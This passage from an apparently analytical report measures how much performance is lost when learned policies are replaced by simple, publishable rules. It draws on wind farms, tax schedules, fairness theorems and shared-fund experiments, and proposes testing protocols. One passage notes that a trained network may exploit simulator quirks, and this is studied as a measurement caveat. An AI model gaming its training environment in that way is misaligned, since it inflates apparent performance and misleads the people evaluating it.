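| No control | 3.22 |
| Price threshold, often used in industry | 1.47 |
| Decision tree of depth 3 | 0.75 |
| Curves and heat maps, limited to effects that experts can justify | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 0.21 |

Using the expert-approved model instead of the network costs €0.37. That is 12 per cent of the gain over no control, but 29 per cent of the gain over the price threshold, which is the relevant figure for a farm that already uses a threshold. The share of performance is not a useful measure here, because the network's cost is so close to zero that the simpler model's is nearly three times as high. If the six months were typical, the loss would be about €4.8 million a year for this 370-megawatt farm.

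### What the measured gap contains

A measured gap between two rules has four parts:

measured gap = form + search + behaviour + error

Form is the performance lost by even the best rule of the chosen kind, such as the best tree with eight leaves. Search is the shortfall between that rule and the one the analysts found. Behaviour is the change in the gap once people respond to the rules, and error comes from limited data. Suppose the city finds a gap of 7 evictions when it applies both rules to past records, and can prove that search accounts for at most 2 of them, so form accounts for at least 5. In a pilot the gap is 6, because some tenants can see from the published tree that they qualify and so apply sooner, which means behaviour contributes about −1.

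Only losses from form and behaviour should count as performance lost to legibility, because more computing can recover what the search missed, and error is not a loss.

**Search.** The most reliable way to check whether a better search would help is to use a program that can prove how good a rule of a given size could be. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes one for rules such as "risk is high if the person has fewer than 5 accounts, or has at least 7 accounts and owes more than $1,000". The program first solves an easier problem, in which a rule may include a fraction of a condition. No real rule can beat the solution to this easier problem. If that solution has an error score of 115 and the best real rule found so far scores 120, a better search could lower the score by at most 5. The proof covers only the data used to fit the rule, and with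 more than a few thousand records the program often runs out of time before it can prove anything.

Without a proof, analysts can compare a quick search with a thorough one. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) did this for policy trees fitted to Medicaid data and found that trees from a partly step-by-step search achieved about the same welfare as the exact ones. Zhang's sentence rule came from a greedy search, which fixes one condition before looking for the next. With 50 facts and three possible conditions for each, a greedy search for a three-condition rule tries about 5,400 combinations, while an exhaustive search tries 243 million. Some of the 23 cents may therefore be due to the greedy search missing a better rule.

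Copying a network can also add to the search loss. Zhang proves that, on the data used for fitting, a sentence fitted directly to profits does at least as well as the sentence that best approximates the network. Where the network is wrong about customers, a copy is wrong too.

To estimate how much performance a rule loses by keeping a simple form, analysts can let it grow until its performance stops improving. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023) compared decision trees of different depths for choosing which letter to send to immigrants to encourage naturalisation. A tree of depth 3 did slightly better than trees of depth 2 and 4, and the researchers used it in the second phase of their experiment. Since a depth-4 tree can express any depth-3 tree, its lower score must come from an imperfect search or estimation error. The comparison therefore gave no sign that depth 3 was too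 simple.

Most of the wind farm's loss came from removing or replacing effects that a market expert could not justify, rather than from the additive form. A version with all the curves the program selected cost €0.36, only €0.15 more than the network. The removals and replacements raised the cost to €0.63, and giving more weight to valuable decisions lowered it to €0.58. One effect the expert could not justify made a farm that had fallen short of its schedule tend to produce still less. That makes sense if the farm is cutting output on purpose, but not if the wind forecast was wrong. An agency that drops parts of a rule because it can't give reasons for them should report that loss separately from the loss due to legibility.

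Analysts should fit both rules on one set of records and compare them on another. In Zhang's data, the coupon raised sales by an average of $2.68 per customer (95 per cent confidence interval $1.63 to $3.73). At the assumed profit margin of 45 per cent, the uncertainty is about 47 cents either way, twice the 23-cent loss. The difference between two rules is usually less uncertain than this, because customers whom both rules treat alike cancel out. The agency should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference by recomputing it on many random samples of the test records.

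Picking the network with the best test score from several makes the reference look slightly better than it is. Scoring the chosen network on a third set of records avoids this. Complex rules also need more data. In the theory that Zhang uses, the limit on how far a fitted rule falls short of the best in its class grows with √(complexity/number of records), so halving that limit for a given complexity takes four times as many records.

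The agency cannot learn from past records how people will respond to a new rule, so it needs a pilot that randomly assigns offices or districts to the network or the legible rule. If the performance gap between the two in the pilot differs from the gap on past records by more than the margin of error, people's responses are the likely cause. People may plan better under a rule they can read, or they may game it, so the agency needs to check separately for gaming.

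### Weak references and flattering simulators

As with the LunarLander network, a weak reference policy makes the performance lost to legibility look smaller than it is. If Zhang had stopped at a causal forest, a standard method that combines many trees to estimate how each customer responds, the reference would have earned $2.78. The sentence rule earned about $2.80, so legibility would have appeared to increase earnings slightly.

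Reference models also go out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score across 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, and 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. An agency that had used XGBoost as its reference would have underestimated the performance lost by using a legible rule on many of those datasets.

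Even a strong reference is only the best policy found so far. *Optimal Policy Learning* (2020) defines a related loss, which economists call "regret", as the maximum achievable welfare minus the welfare of the policy actually run. The price of legibility understates regret whenever a better policy remains undiscovered. An agency should therefore try several methods, train the best one for longer, and say when it last looked for a better policy.

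A simulator can also overstate the performance lost by using a legible rule. A network that practises for millions of rounds may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator, such as simulated tenants who always answer letters within a week. A decision tree with eight leaves has little room to do this. In the simulator where both were trained, the network might prevent 150 evictions and the tree 136, a gap of 14. In a second simulator, they might prevent 138 and 135, a gap of 3. The second simulator should come from different data or different people, because two versions of the same program probably share the same quirks.

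### The argument that the price is often near zero

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that an accurate rule usually does not have to be complicated, contrary to a common assumption. Her claim applies to tables of data with noisy outcomes, meaning outcomes that the recorded facts do not fully determine. If simple models predict as well as black boxes, she argues, there is no good reason to use a black box for high-stakes decisions.

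Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

If the best model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 21 per cent. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set must contain simple models. The idea is that simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so if a complicated model can change a good deal without losing accuracy, one of its equally accurate neighbours is probably simple.

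*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noisy problems tend to have large Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well. Noise makes complicated models fit accidents in the data, so they do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are about equally good. Among these, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

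*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) supports the theory with practical cases. When Rudin predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that his models using 27 to 36 facts all performed equally well. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

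These cases show that a model experts can inspect may perform just as well as one they can't. They are weaker evidence about rules for the public, because few borrowers could plan around a scorecard with 27 facts. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes models made of curves, which many people would struggle to apply. When Jung and colleagues limited scores to five facts, the scores lost some accuracy on average.

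Rudin also writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems. TabPFN's lead of 0.026 suggests that they now have a small advantage. Zhang's data are harder to reconcile with her view. They are very noisy, since only 3.6 per cent of customers bought anything that month, yet the sentence rule lost over a third of the gain. She could reply that a better search or a slightly richer rule would have closed the gap.

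### Where the argument fails

Rudin accepts that the argument may not hold where there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and large networks are far better than simple models at recognising it. Distillation can also involve noise-free data, since a network may always take the same action in the same situation. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with several colleagues, makes the same distinction. It says that approximating an existing model generally loses accuracy, while fitting a simple model to real, noisy outcomes does not. An agency that finds a large gap after distillation should therefore try fitting a rule to the outcomes before concluding that a legible rule must perform much worse.

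The argument also holds only if simple models can approximate the complicated ones, which may be impossible when many facts interact. Suppose the best training course for a jobseeker depends on the combination of trade and region. With 20 trades and 10 regions there are 200 combinations, and if similar combinations have unrelated best courses, no short decision tree or sum of points will get most of them right. The agency could publish a table of all 200, which would let people look up their own course but would be hard to learn.

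The theory concerns separate predictions, so long sequences of actions raise a different problem. If disagreements are independent, a rule that agrees with the reference at 99 per cent of steps has a 13 per cent chance of matching it for 200 steps in a row. Errors can also compound, as they do when a tree simply copies a network's records. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) derives a limit on how far a simple policy's performance can fall below the expert's, and trains the simple policy to reduce that limit.

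### Simple and optimal income taxes

Economists have studied how much performance is lost by using simple rules for longer in income tax than in any other area. In 1971 James Mirrlees calculated the best possible tax schedule for a model economy and found it was close to a flat tax, which implied that a flat tax would perform almost as well. Later economists made different assumptions and found schedules with different shapes.

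Heathcote and Tsujiyama (2021), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, compared two simple schedules with the optimum in a model of the US economy. People in the model differ in earning power and choose how much to work. One simple schedule is a flat tax with a grant: everyone receives $20,747 and pays 49.2 per cent of their earnings. The other is a power function,

tax = y − λ × y^(1 − τ)

where y is income, λ sets the general level of tax and τ sets how steeply rates rise. A negative result means that the household receives money. The optimal schedule may take any shape, as long as tax depends only on income. The welfare gain is the percentage rise in everyone's consumption that would be worth as much as the reform.

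| Schedule | Welfare gain over the current system | Share of the possible gain | Net transfer to the lowest earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US system (approximation) | 0 | 0 | $1,753 |
| Best flat tax with a grant | 1.36% | 66% | $20,111 |
| Best power function | 1.65% | 80% | $4,632 |
| Optimal schedule | 2.07% | 100% | $15,400 |

The flat tax therefore loses 0.71 per cent of consumption, or 34 per cent of the gain, and the power function loses 0.42 per cent, or 20 per cent. The flat tax is much easier to work out by hand. But the optimal schedule depends on only one fact, so the government could also publish it as a table. These figures therefore measure the loss from requiring a short formula more than the loss from requiring legibility.

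These results assume a government that gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Heathcote and Tsujiyama also calculated the weights under which the current US system is the best power function, and these favour high earners. With those weights, moving to the optimal schedule gains only 0.05 per cent of consumption. Keeping the power function would give up 100 per cent of the possible gain, but that gain is tiny. How much welfare a simple rule loses depends on the objective, so an agency whose objective is disputed should calculate this loss under more than one objective.

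### Who bears the loss

An average welfare gain can hide large losses for particular people. The power function comes closer to the optimum than the flat tax does, but it gives the lowest earners less than a third of what they would receive under the optimal schedule. The flat tax gives them more than the optimal schedule would.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a rule can reduce both efficiency and equity, although people often expect simple rules to be fairer because they are easier to inspect. In their model, an agency ranks applicants for a limited number of places. Efficiency is the average merit of those it admits, and equity is the share of them from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts applicants into categories by fixing some facts and ignoring others, as a decision tree does, and ranks each category by its average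 merit. For every such rule, another does at least as well on both measures however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places on a training scheme, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Applicants succeed only if they have both a school certificate and a good work sample. In the advantaged group, 90 per cent have the certificate and 80 per cent have a good sample. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. The two are independent within each group. To keep the rule simple, the agency ignores the work sample and draws lots among the 1,000 people with certificates.

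| Rule | Expected successes | Expected places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate only | 74 | 10 |
| Certificate only, but first admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants who have both | 79 | 27 |
| Certificate only, but prefer the advantaged group | 80 | 0 |
| Both facts, ignoring group, with lots among equals | 100 | 3 |

Admitting the 20 strongest disadvantaged applicants first improves on the simple rule in both respects. The simple rule gave these applicants no way to show their work. Preferring the advantaged group illustrates a second theorem. Once the agency ignores work samples, group membership becomes a clue to their quality, which gives an agency that cares only about success a reason to discriminate. It has no such reason when it uses both facts.

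The better rule in this example uses group membership, which the law may forbid. The full rule that ignores it admits only 3 disadvantaged applicants, fewer than the simple rule does. An agency therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that its neural network would be fairer than a short tree.

The theorem also assumes that merit does not depend on group once all the facts are known, that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average merit, and that the disadvantaged group's representation falls at every step up in merit. Lower average merit in that group is not enough, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the group has a lower average but more of the very best applicants, and no other rule improves on a particular simple rule in both respects. They leave open whether the theorem extends to weighted sums, so it applies to trees but not necessarily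 to point scores.

Evaluators should calculate the loss to each group, and to individuals where the data allow it. People with unusual circumstances deserve particular attention, because a simple rule treats them like the more typical people in their category.

### A reporting template

The template below uses the eviction example, with invented entries for the details not given above.

| Item | Example entry |
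|---|---|
| Objective and unit | Evictions prevented per year |
| Present rule | 100 |
| Reference policy | 140; neural network, the best of five methods; last search for a better one in October 2026 |
| Legible rule | 134; decision tree with eight leaves |
| Loss in units | 6 evictions a year (95% interval: 2 to 10) |
| Share of the gain lost | 15% |
| Share of performance lost | 4.3% |
| Form | At least 5 |
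| Search | At most 2, from a proven bound |
| Behaviour | About −1, from comparing the pilot with past records |
| Error | Up to 4 either way |
| Where measured | Pilot in 40 housing offices, assigned at random |
| Gap in a second simulator | 5 |
| Result under another objective | 9% of the gain lost if preventing a family's eviction counts double |
| Who bears the loss | 4 of the 6 evictions are of tenants under 25, who make up a fifth of applicants |
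| Parts removed for lack of a reason | One question about previous addresses; cost 1 eviction a year, included in form |

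## Testing whether people can understand and follow the rule

Most public rules work only if people respond to them in the right way, and small differences in the response can matter a great deal. In the shared-fund game of Koster and colleagues, whatever players put back grows by 40 per cent. If a manager hands out the whole fund each round, players must therefore return about 71 per cent of it (1/1.4) to keep it steady. If they return 65 per cent, the fund shrinks from 200 units to about 5 over 40 rounds, and the four players keep about 760 units in total. If they return 72 per cent, the fund stays full and they keep 2,240.

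A legible rule can therefore do much better with real people than it did in simulation. The first simulated players in that study were trained on the behavior of people who had to guess how the manager worked, so they could not be used to predict what players would do after reading the rule. If the text convinced players that they would earn more by putting back slightly more, they might earn far more than the simulation predicted. A confusing text could lower their earnings just as much. Players who understand the rule may also be better able to game it.

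There is some evidence that a simple instruction can help people improve in ways it does not mention. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), people ran a virtual kitchen by assigning cooking tasks to workers with different abilities. An algorithm searched for a one-line tip of the form "in this situation, do that". It estimated how much each tip would help a player who followed it whenever it applied and otherwise played as before. The chosen tips improved performance, and as players gained experience they also improved in ways the tips did not mention. The algorithm's estimates did not include these further gains. However, the tips were optional advice about a task, so the result may not carry over to public rules.

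### The shared-fund experiments

The shared-fund study appeared as a preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), and in a journal in 2025. A sample screen in the preprint shows the players' dilemma. Each player receives 50 units, and they put back 14, 0, 0 and 28. The two who put back nothing keep the most, but the fund falls from 200 units to 58.8, leaving less for everyone to share in the next round.

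The researchers built cloned players to train the network that manages the fund. Each clone is a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. It takes in what a real player sees (the four offers, the four previous contributions and the size of the fund) and predicts what fraction of their offer the player will put back. The researchers kept four versions of the clone and drew from them at random to form groups of four.

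Experiment 1 compared the trained network with three other managers, using 160 new groups of four people, 40 for each manager. One of the other managers shared the fund equally, one shared it in proportion to what players had just put back, and one gave equal weight to both methods. Nobody told the players how their manager worked.

Equal sharing rewarded free riders, and only 5 per cent of those games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving anything. Under the mixed rule, 30 per cent did. Under proportional sharing, 60 per cent of games reached the end with at least one active player, but none with all four. A player who puts back nothing under that rule receives nothing in the next round, and so can never put anything back again. With the network, 65 per cent of games reached the end with at least one active player, and in more than half of those all four were still active.

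According to Koster and colleagues, the network's groups kept about 150 per cent more than the proportional groups and shared it more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the network and just under 0.4 under proportional sharing.

### Deriving the formula

The three hand-written managers in Experiment 1 each share a fixed portion w of the fund equally and the rest in proportion to contributions. Setting w to 1 gives equal shares, 0 gives proportional shares, and 0.5 gives the mixture. The researchers had noticed that the network shared more equally when the fund was fuller, so they let w rise with the size of the fund, R:

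w = (R/200)ᵏ

They tried 101 values of k on the clones. With k near 0, the manager shares almost equally at any level. With a very large k, it shares in proportion to contributions until the fund is almost exactly full. The clones kept the most when k was about 22, which gives these results:

| Fund (R) | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to a player who put back nothing | Offer to a player who put back half the total |
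|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 | 80 |
| 169 | 0.02 | 1 | 83 |
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0 | 50 |

The exponent has to be high because players who have dropped out can't take a proper part in the game if the manager readmits them while the fund is still small. Koster and colleagues found that the manager offers them too little at that stage.

The row for 169 units marks a threshold that is hard to see in the formula. Players can put back only whole units, so someone offered less than one unit can't put back anything. A player who put back nothing is offered only a quarter of the equal portion, w × R/4, which reaches one unit when the fund holds about 169. Until then, she can't start contributing again. The game calls the units flowers, so a designer could tell players, "If you put nothing back, you will get almost nothing until the field holds about 170 flowers." That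 would help a player more than either the formula or the researchers' vague description.

### The formula against the network

Experiment 2 compared the formula, the network and proportional sharing, with 40 groups of people under each. Groups under the formula and the network both kept more than groups under proportional sharing, and did not differ significantly from each other. The formula also produced more equal earnings than either alternative.

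This is good evidence that the formula captured most of what the network had learned, but the two may still have differed slightly. With 40 groups on each side, a study has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large.

The results were also close to the clones' predictions, even though the clones were never given an explanation of any manager. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explaining the formula made it work better, but it does not rule this out, because no group played under the formula without an explanation.

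For Experiment 3, the researchers trained new clones on all the games collected so far, including those played under the network and the formula, and then trained a new network on these clones. They tested it against the formula, with 80 groups playing under each. This time the network's groups kept more. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen network group would have kept more than a randomly chosen formula group about 61 per cent of the time. The formula group would have had more equal earnings about 76 per cent of the time. An agency that cared only about the total would choose the network, but one that also cared about equality might reasonably choose the formula, even if it placed no value on legibility.

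**Experiment 4** tested whether the results would last as players gained experience. Forty groups played three games in a row under the new network, and another 40 did so under proportional sharing. The proportional players received an unusually full explanation, including that the fund would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer. They still kept less than the network's players in every game, and the gap widened. A randomly chosen network group would have beaten a proportional one about 64 per cent of the time in the first game and 89 per cent in the third.

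People can therefore understand a rule and still get poor results from it. The explanation also told the proportional players that anyone who took more than 29 per cent might earn more than the others. This was true, but it may have encouraged them to take more. The researchers did not include the formula in this experiment, so nobody knows whether its results would have improved with practice as the network's did.

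### Why the players' ratings are hard to interpret

After Experiments 2 and 3, players used a five-point scale to rate statements about their manager, such as "The manager's policy was easy to understand." Groups managed by the network earned more in Experiment 3, but players rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. They were also more eager to play under the formula again.

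The ratings do not establish that people like legible rules. The researchers explained to the formula's players how it worked, but told the network's players only its objective. Players may have found the formula easier to understand simply because someone had described it to them. They may also have preferred it because it left them with more equal earnings. Each player also played under only one of the two managers, so no player compared them directly.

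A better experiment would have four groups, two playing under the formula and two under the network. For each manager, one group would read how it behaves and the other would read only the manager's goal. The researchers could have described the network's behaviour, since they knew that it shared more equally when the fund was full and usually readmitted free riders after a few rounds. If players still preferred the formula when both managers were described, the explanation alone could not account for the preference.

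The ratings also measure how well players thought they understood the rule. Nobody asked them to predict an offer, although their predictions would have been easy to score.

### Votes for a rule that nobody explained

In their earlier Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues asked people to choose between rules directly. Four players each received between 2 and 10 coins per round and could put some of them into a joint project, which multiplied them by 1.6. A rule then divided the proceeds among the players. Each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted. The share of votes for a rule set the chance that the group would play its final paid rounds under it, so players had a reason to vote for the rule they wanted.

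The researchers had trained the AI-designed rule to win votes from simulated players. It won most of the votes against every alternative:

| Alternative | Share of votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
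| People trained for about an hour to act as referees | 62.4% |

The result against the third alternative depended on how unequal players' starting amounts were. When they were most unequal, the AI-designed rule won only 47.4 per cent of the votes, which was not reliably different from half.

The comparison with the other AI rule shows why real people's behaviour matters. That rule was trained on simulated players who learned to earn as much as possible for themselves. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the poorer players the rule was supposed to favour. When everyone started with the same amount, real players had no clear preference between the two AI rules.

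Players learned all of these rules by experience, so their votes are evidence about a rule's results, not its text. Koster and colleagues had given the AI system no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that people could describe its rule. The rule paid players largely according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. This is fairly easy to explain, but the researchers did not test explaining it to players, and they left open whether an explanation would have changed people's behavior.

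Their questionnaire also gives a reason to distrust people's ratings of their own understanding. Players rated the AI-designed rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, although hardly any rule is simpler than dividing the money by four. They may have been thinking about how well they could predict their earnings, which under equal shares depended heavily on the other players' choices.

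### Simulated people cannot read

A distilled rule can also outperform its source for reasons unrelated to comprehension. In the 2026 study by Oin and colleagues, 50 simulated people connected in a web share resources with their neighbours, and each tends to copy neighbours who are doing better. The researchers trained a neural network to divide the resources, using runs of 200 steps, and then tested it for 20,000 steps on newly generated webs. On two of the four types of web, cooperation rose and then declined.

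One of the rules distilled from the network kept cooperation high on all four types. Since the simulated people never read the rule, this advantage must come from how the rule allocates resources. The rule may be less sensitive to quirks of the webs on which the network was trained.

The distilled rule is also too complicated for most people to use. It mixes equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and an extra share for the person at the centre of each local group. The weights depend on how many neighbours that person has and how much the group owns. The study is useful evidence that simplification can make a rule more robust, but an agency can't use it to predict how people would respond to the text.

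### Flowcharts that people followed imperfectly

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, distilled strategies into flowcharts and then measured how closely people followed them. In their game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths, collecting rewards and penalties. Before choosing a path, the player can pay $1 of game money to reveal the value at any point on the tree. A good strategy specifies which points to check and when to stop.

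The researchers first calculated the best strategy, then used an algorithm called AI-Interpret to simplify it:

1. Record the choices that the best strategy makes in many games.
2. Sort similar choices into groups.
3. Search for a short logical rule that describes all the groups and earns enough in simulation.
4. If there is no such rule, drop the group that is hardest to describe and search again.

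Dropping groups lets the algorithm ignore unusual choices that would make the rule long. Across 12 test problems, its rules achieved an average of 87.3 per cent of the best possible return. The method it builds on averaged 19.5 per cent, largely because it usually failed to find any rule.

For the experiments, the researchers turned three of the rules into flowcharts by manually rewriting each logical condition as a question. They revised the wording after trying it on pilot participants. The table compares average scores per game, in game dollars.

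| Where the rewards vary most | Best strategy | Flowchart, followed exactly | People with the flowchart | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the path | 39.97 | 39.17 | 34.47 | 28.41 |
| At the start of the path | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.02 | 22.75 |
| Equally at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 5.95 | 4.17 |

The flowcharts helped, although the improvement in the second row was not statistically significant. People there tended to check the nearest rewards first without advice, which was already a good strategy.

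In the first two tasks, people's departures from the flowchart cost far more than simplifying the strategy did. In the first, simplification cost 0.80 dollars and imperfect use cost another 4.70, even though the flowchart was very simple. It told players to check the ends of the paths until they found a reward of 48 and then stop. An agency that measured only the performance of the written rule would have missed most of the loss.

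In the third task, by contrast, simplification cost more (2.30 dollars) than imperfect use (1.08 dollars). But those participants had much more training, and their sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of about 10. To leave the training early, they had to answer each type of question in the flowchart at least 15 times, with at least 75 per cent accuracy. The researchers also excluded 30 of the 149 people recruited for needing four or more attempts to pass a quiz. That is reasonable in a study of whether a flowchart can help, but a public rule also applies to people who would struggle with the quiz.

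Skirzyński and colleagues also counted how many of each person's clicks agreed with the flowchart. In the first task, the median agreement was 74 per cent for people who had the flowchart and 47 per cent for people who had never seen it. A comprehension test needs a comparison group like this because people can get many answers right by common sense. However, the researchers paid the flowchart group for following the flowchart and the other group for their score, so some of the difference may come from the groups' different goals.

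A final experiment compared giving people flowcharts with telling them after each game whether they had chosen the right path. The median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. Both groups improved with practice, but the feedback group did not catch up over ten games. An agency should not assume that people will learn an unexplained rule from its decisions, especially if they encounter the rule only once a year.

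### How people misread real tax and benefit rules

Participants in these experiments had time to read and were paid. Outside the laboratory, people often misunderstand rules that governments have published for decades.

In *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) asked Americans to forecast the federal income tax due at different incomes and rewarded accurate answers. They estimate that 43 per cent of people apply their average tax rate to any extra income, a shortcut called ironing. Suppose a country charges no tax on the first £10,000 of income, 20 per cent on the next £20,000 and 40 per cent above that. Someone who earns £40,000 pays £8,000, an average of 20 per cent. If she earns another £1,000 in overtime, she will keep £600, but if she uses the shortcut she will expect to keep £800.

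Systems such as the AI Economist produce short tax schedules with rates that anyone can look up. Even so, many people would respond to a different schedule from the one the designers optimised, because they "iron" it, assuming that their average tax rate also applies to any extra income. A test can easily miss this mistake, since a person who irons may know exactly how much tax she pays now and go wrong only when she considers working more.

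The wording of a letter can affect how many people claim a benefit, even if the rule stays the same. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, tested this with the US tax authority, using the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. They sent letters to 35,050 people who had failed to claim a combined $26 million despite an earlier notice. About 14 per cent claimed after receiving a complex letter, and about 23 per cent after a simpler one.

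The experiment can't distinguish people who misread the complex letter from people who gave up on it, but neither group got the money. Most people did not respond to the simpler letter either. Clearer text is still worth having, but an agency should not expect everyone to respond to it.

### A test protocol

The protocol below is for a rule that people need to use themselves, such as a decision tree for a hardship fund. If officials apply the rule, they should take the test as well.

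**Sample.** The agency should draw people at random from those the rule will bind, including some who would be refused under it. Online volunteers are a poor substitute. Koster and colleagues recruited volunteers from a website in the UK and the US and collected no demographic data, so they could not tell whether the formula was harder for some groups. A reasonable sample is 400 people for each version of the text, with at least 100 from any group that may struggle, such as people who read the language poorly. A result of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 400 people and about 8 points with 100.

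**Tasks.** Participants should receive the text exactly as the agency would publish it, along with anything they could use at home, such as a calculator. They then answer questions about their own circumstances:

1. What would the rule give you today?
2. What would it give you if you worked an extra shift each week?
3. What would it give you if you moved in with a relative?
4. What would it give you if you did both?
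5. Here is a decision letter based on your details. Is it correct, and if not, what is wrong?

The questions about changes would catch people who "iron", meaning they use the average rate where the marginal rate applies. The letter should contain a mistake for only half the participants, so that participants cannot pass by always reporting one. A separate group should answer the same questions after reading only the rule's purpose, to measure how many they can get right using common sense alone.

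The agency also has to allow for guessing. If a question has m possible answers and people who don't know choose at random, then

share who know = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If 80 per cent of participants answer a yes-or-no question correctly, only about 60 per cent know the answer, because about half of those who guess will be right. Asking for an amount mostly avoids this problem. Participants should also be able to answer "I would ask for help", because people who know they are unsure are less likely to make a serious mistake than people who are confident but wrong.

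There is no standard pass mark for public rules, but medicine leaflets offer a precedent. Under the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, at least 16 out of 20 test readers should be able to find and understand each piece of information in a leaflet. Eighty per cent seems a sensible minimum for a public rule too, but 20 people are too few to show that a rule meets it. If 16 out of 20 succeed, the true figure could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. If the agency tests 400 people and at least 336 answer correctly, it can be reasonably confident that the true figure is at least 80 per cent.

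The agency should set the pass mark before the test and apply it to each question separately, so that good results on easy questions do not hide a failure on a hard one. It should count everyone who starts the test, including those who give up, and report the results for each group, since a good average can hide a group that mostly fails.

If the text fails the test, the agency should rewrite it and test it on new people before changing the rule. The tax-credit experiment shows how much wording alone can matter. If several rewrites fail, the rule itself is probably too complicated.

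**Shorter and longer versions.** The agency should assign people at random to versions of the rule with, say, four, eight and sixteen leaves. It can then combine their answers with the performance of each version in simulation. Suppose a fuel grant prevents disconnections only if eligible households realise that they qualify and apply. These figures are invented:

| Version | Disconnections prevented if every eligible household applies | Eligible households that realise they qualify | Disconnections prevented in practice |
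|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| 8 leaves | 220 | 85% | 187 |
| 16 leaves | 230 | 70% | 161 |

The longest version performs best in simulation but worst in practice. This calculation assumes that everyone who realises they qualify applies, and that the households that miss out would have benefited as much as the rest. With 400 people per version, the test would reliably detect the drop from 85 to 70 per cent, but probably not the one from 90 to 85. The agency could therefore reject the longest version on this evidence, but would need a larger test to choose between the other two.

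People who answer questions about the rule correctly may still not follow it, so the last stage is a trial in which they make decisions with real money at stake. Some participants should read the rule and others only its purpose, to isolate the effect of the text. The trial can use volunteers in a game, whereas applying an unpublished rule to real claimants may be unlawful. When participants affect one another's results, as in the shared fund, the agency must count groups rather than individuals, so 160 people in groups of four provide only 40 independent results. The trial should run for several rounds, because the gap between the managers in Experiment 4 was much larger by the third game than in the first.

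## Checking how people will game a published rule

People who understand a rule can also work out which facts to change to get a better result. They are gaming the rule if the change doesn't affect what the rule is meant to measure. For example, if a city judges need partly by the expenses that tenants report, a tenant who invents expenses gets a larger grant but is no poorer.

The rule is meant to encourage other responses. Players under the shared-fund formula put back more to earn a larger share, which keeps the fund full. A defendant who attends every hearing to keep her bail score low is doing what the court wants. An agency can test a response by asking whether it would be pleased if everyone responded that way.

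Some responses fail that test but aren't gaming. Someone who turns down shifts to stay under an income limit really does have less money. Checking her payslips won't help, but replacing the limit with a gradual formula would.

### Why a good fit to past records can mislead

Analysts usually fit a rule to records collected when no decisions depended on them. For instance, people with high incomes may make more phone calls, so calls help to predict income. Once a lender rewards calls, people can make more of them without earning more. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A policy learned in simulation has the same weakness if the simulated people could not misreport.

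Gaming would do little harm to accuracy if everyone did it equally, because the agency could subtract the same amount from every claim. The harm comes from some people gaming the rule more than others, because the agency then mistakes their skill at gaming for need.

Suppose a hardship fund wants to pay each household its monthly shortfall and has two imperfect measures of it. In past records, households' own reports are typically off by £30 and estimates from bank statements by £60. If the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives the report a weight of 0.8 and the bank estimate 0.2, and is typically off by £27.

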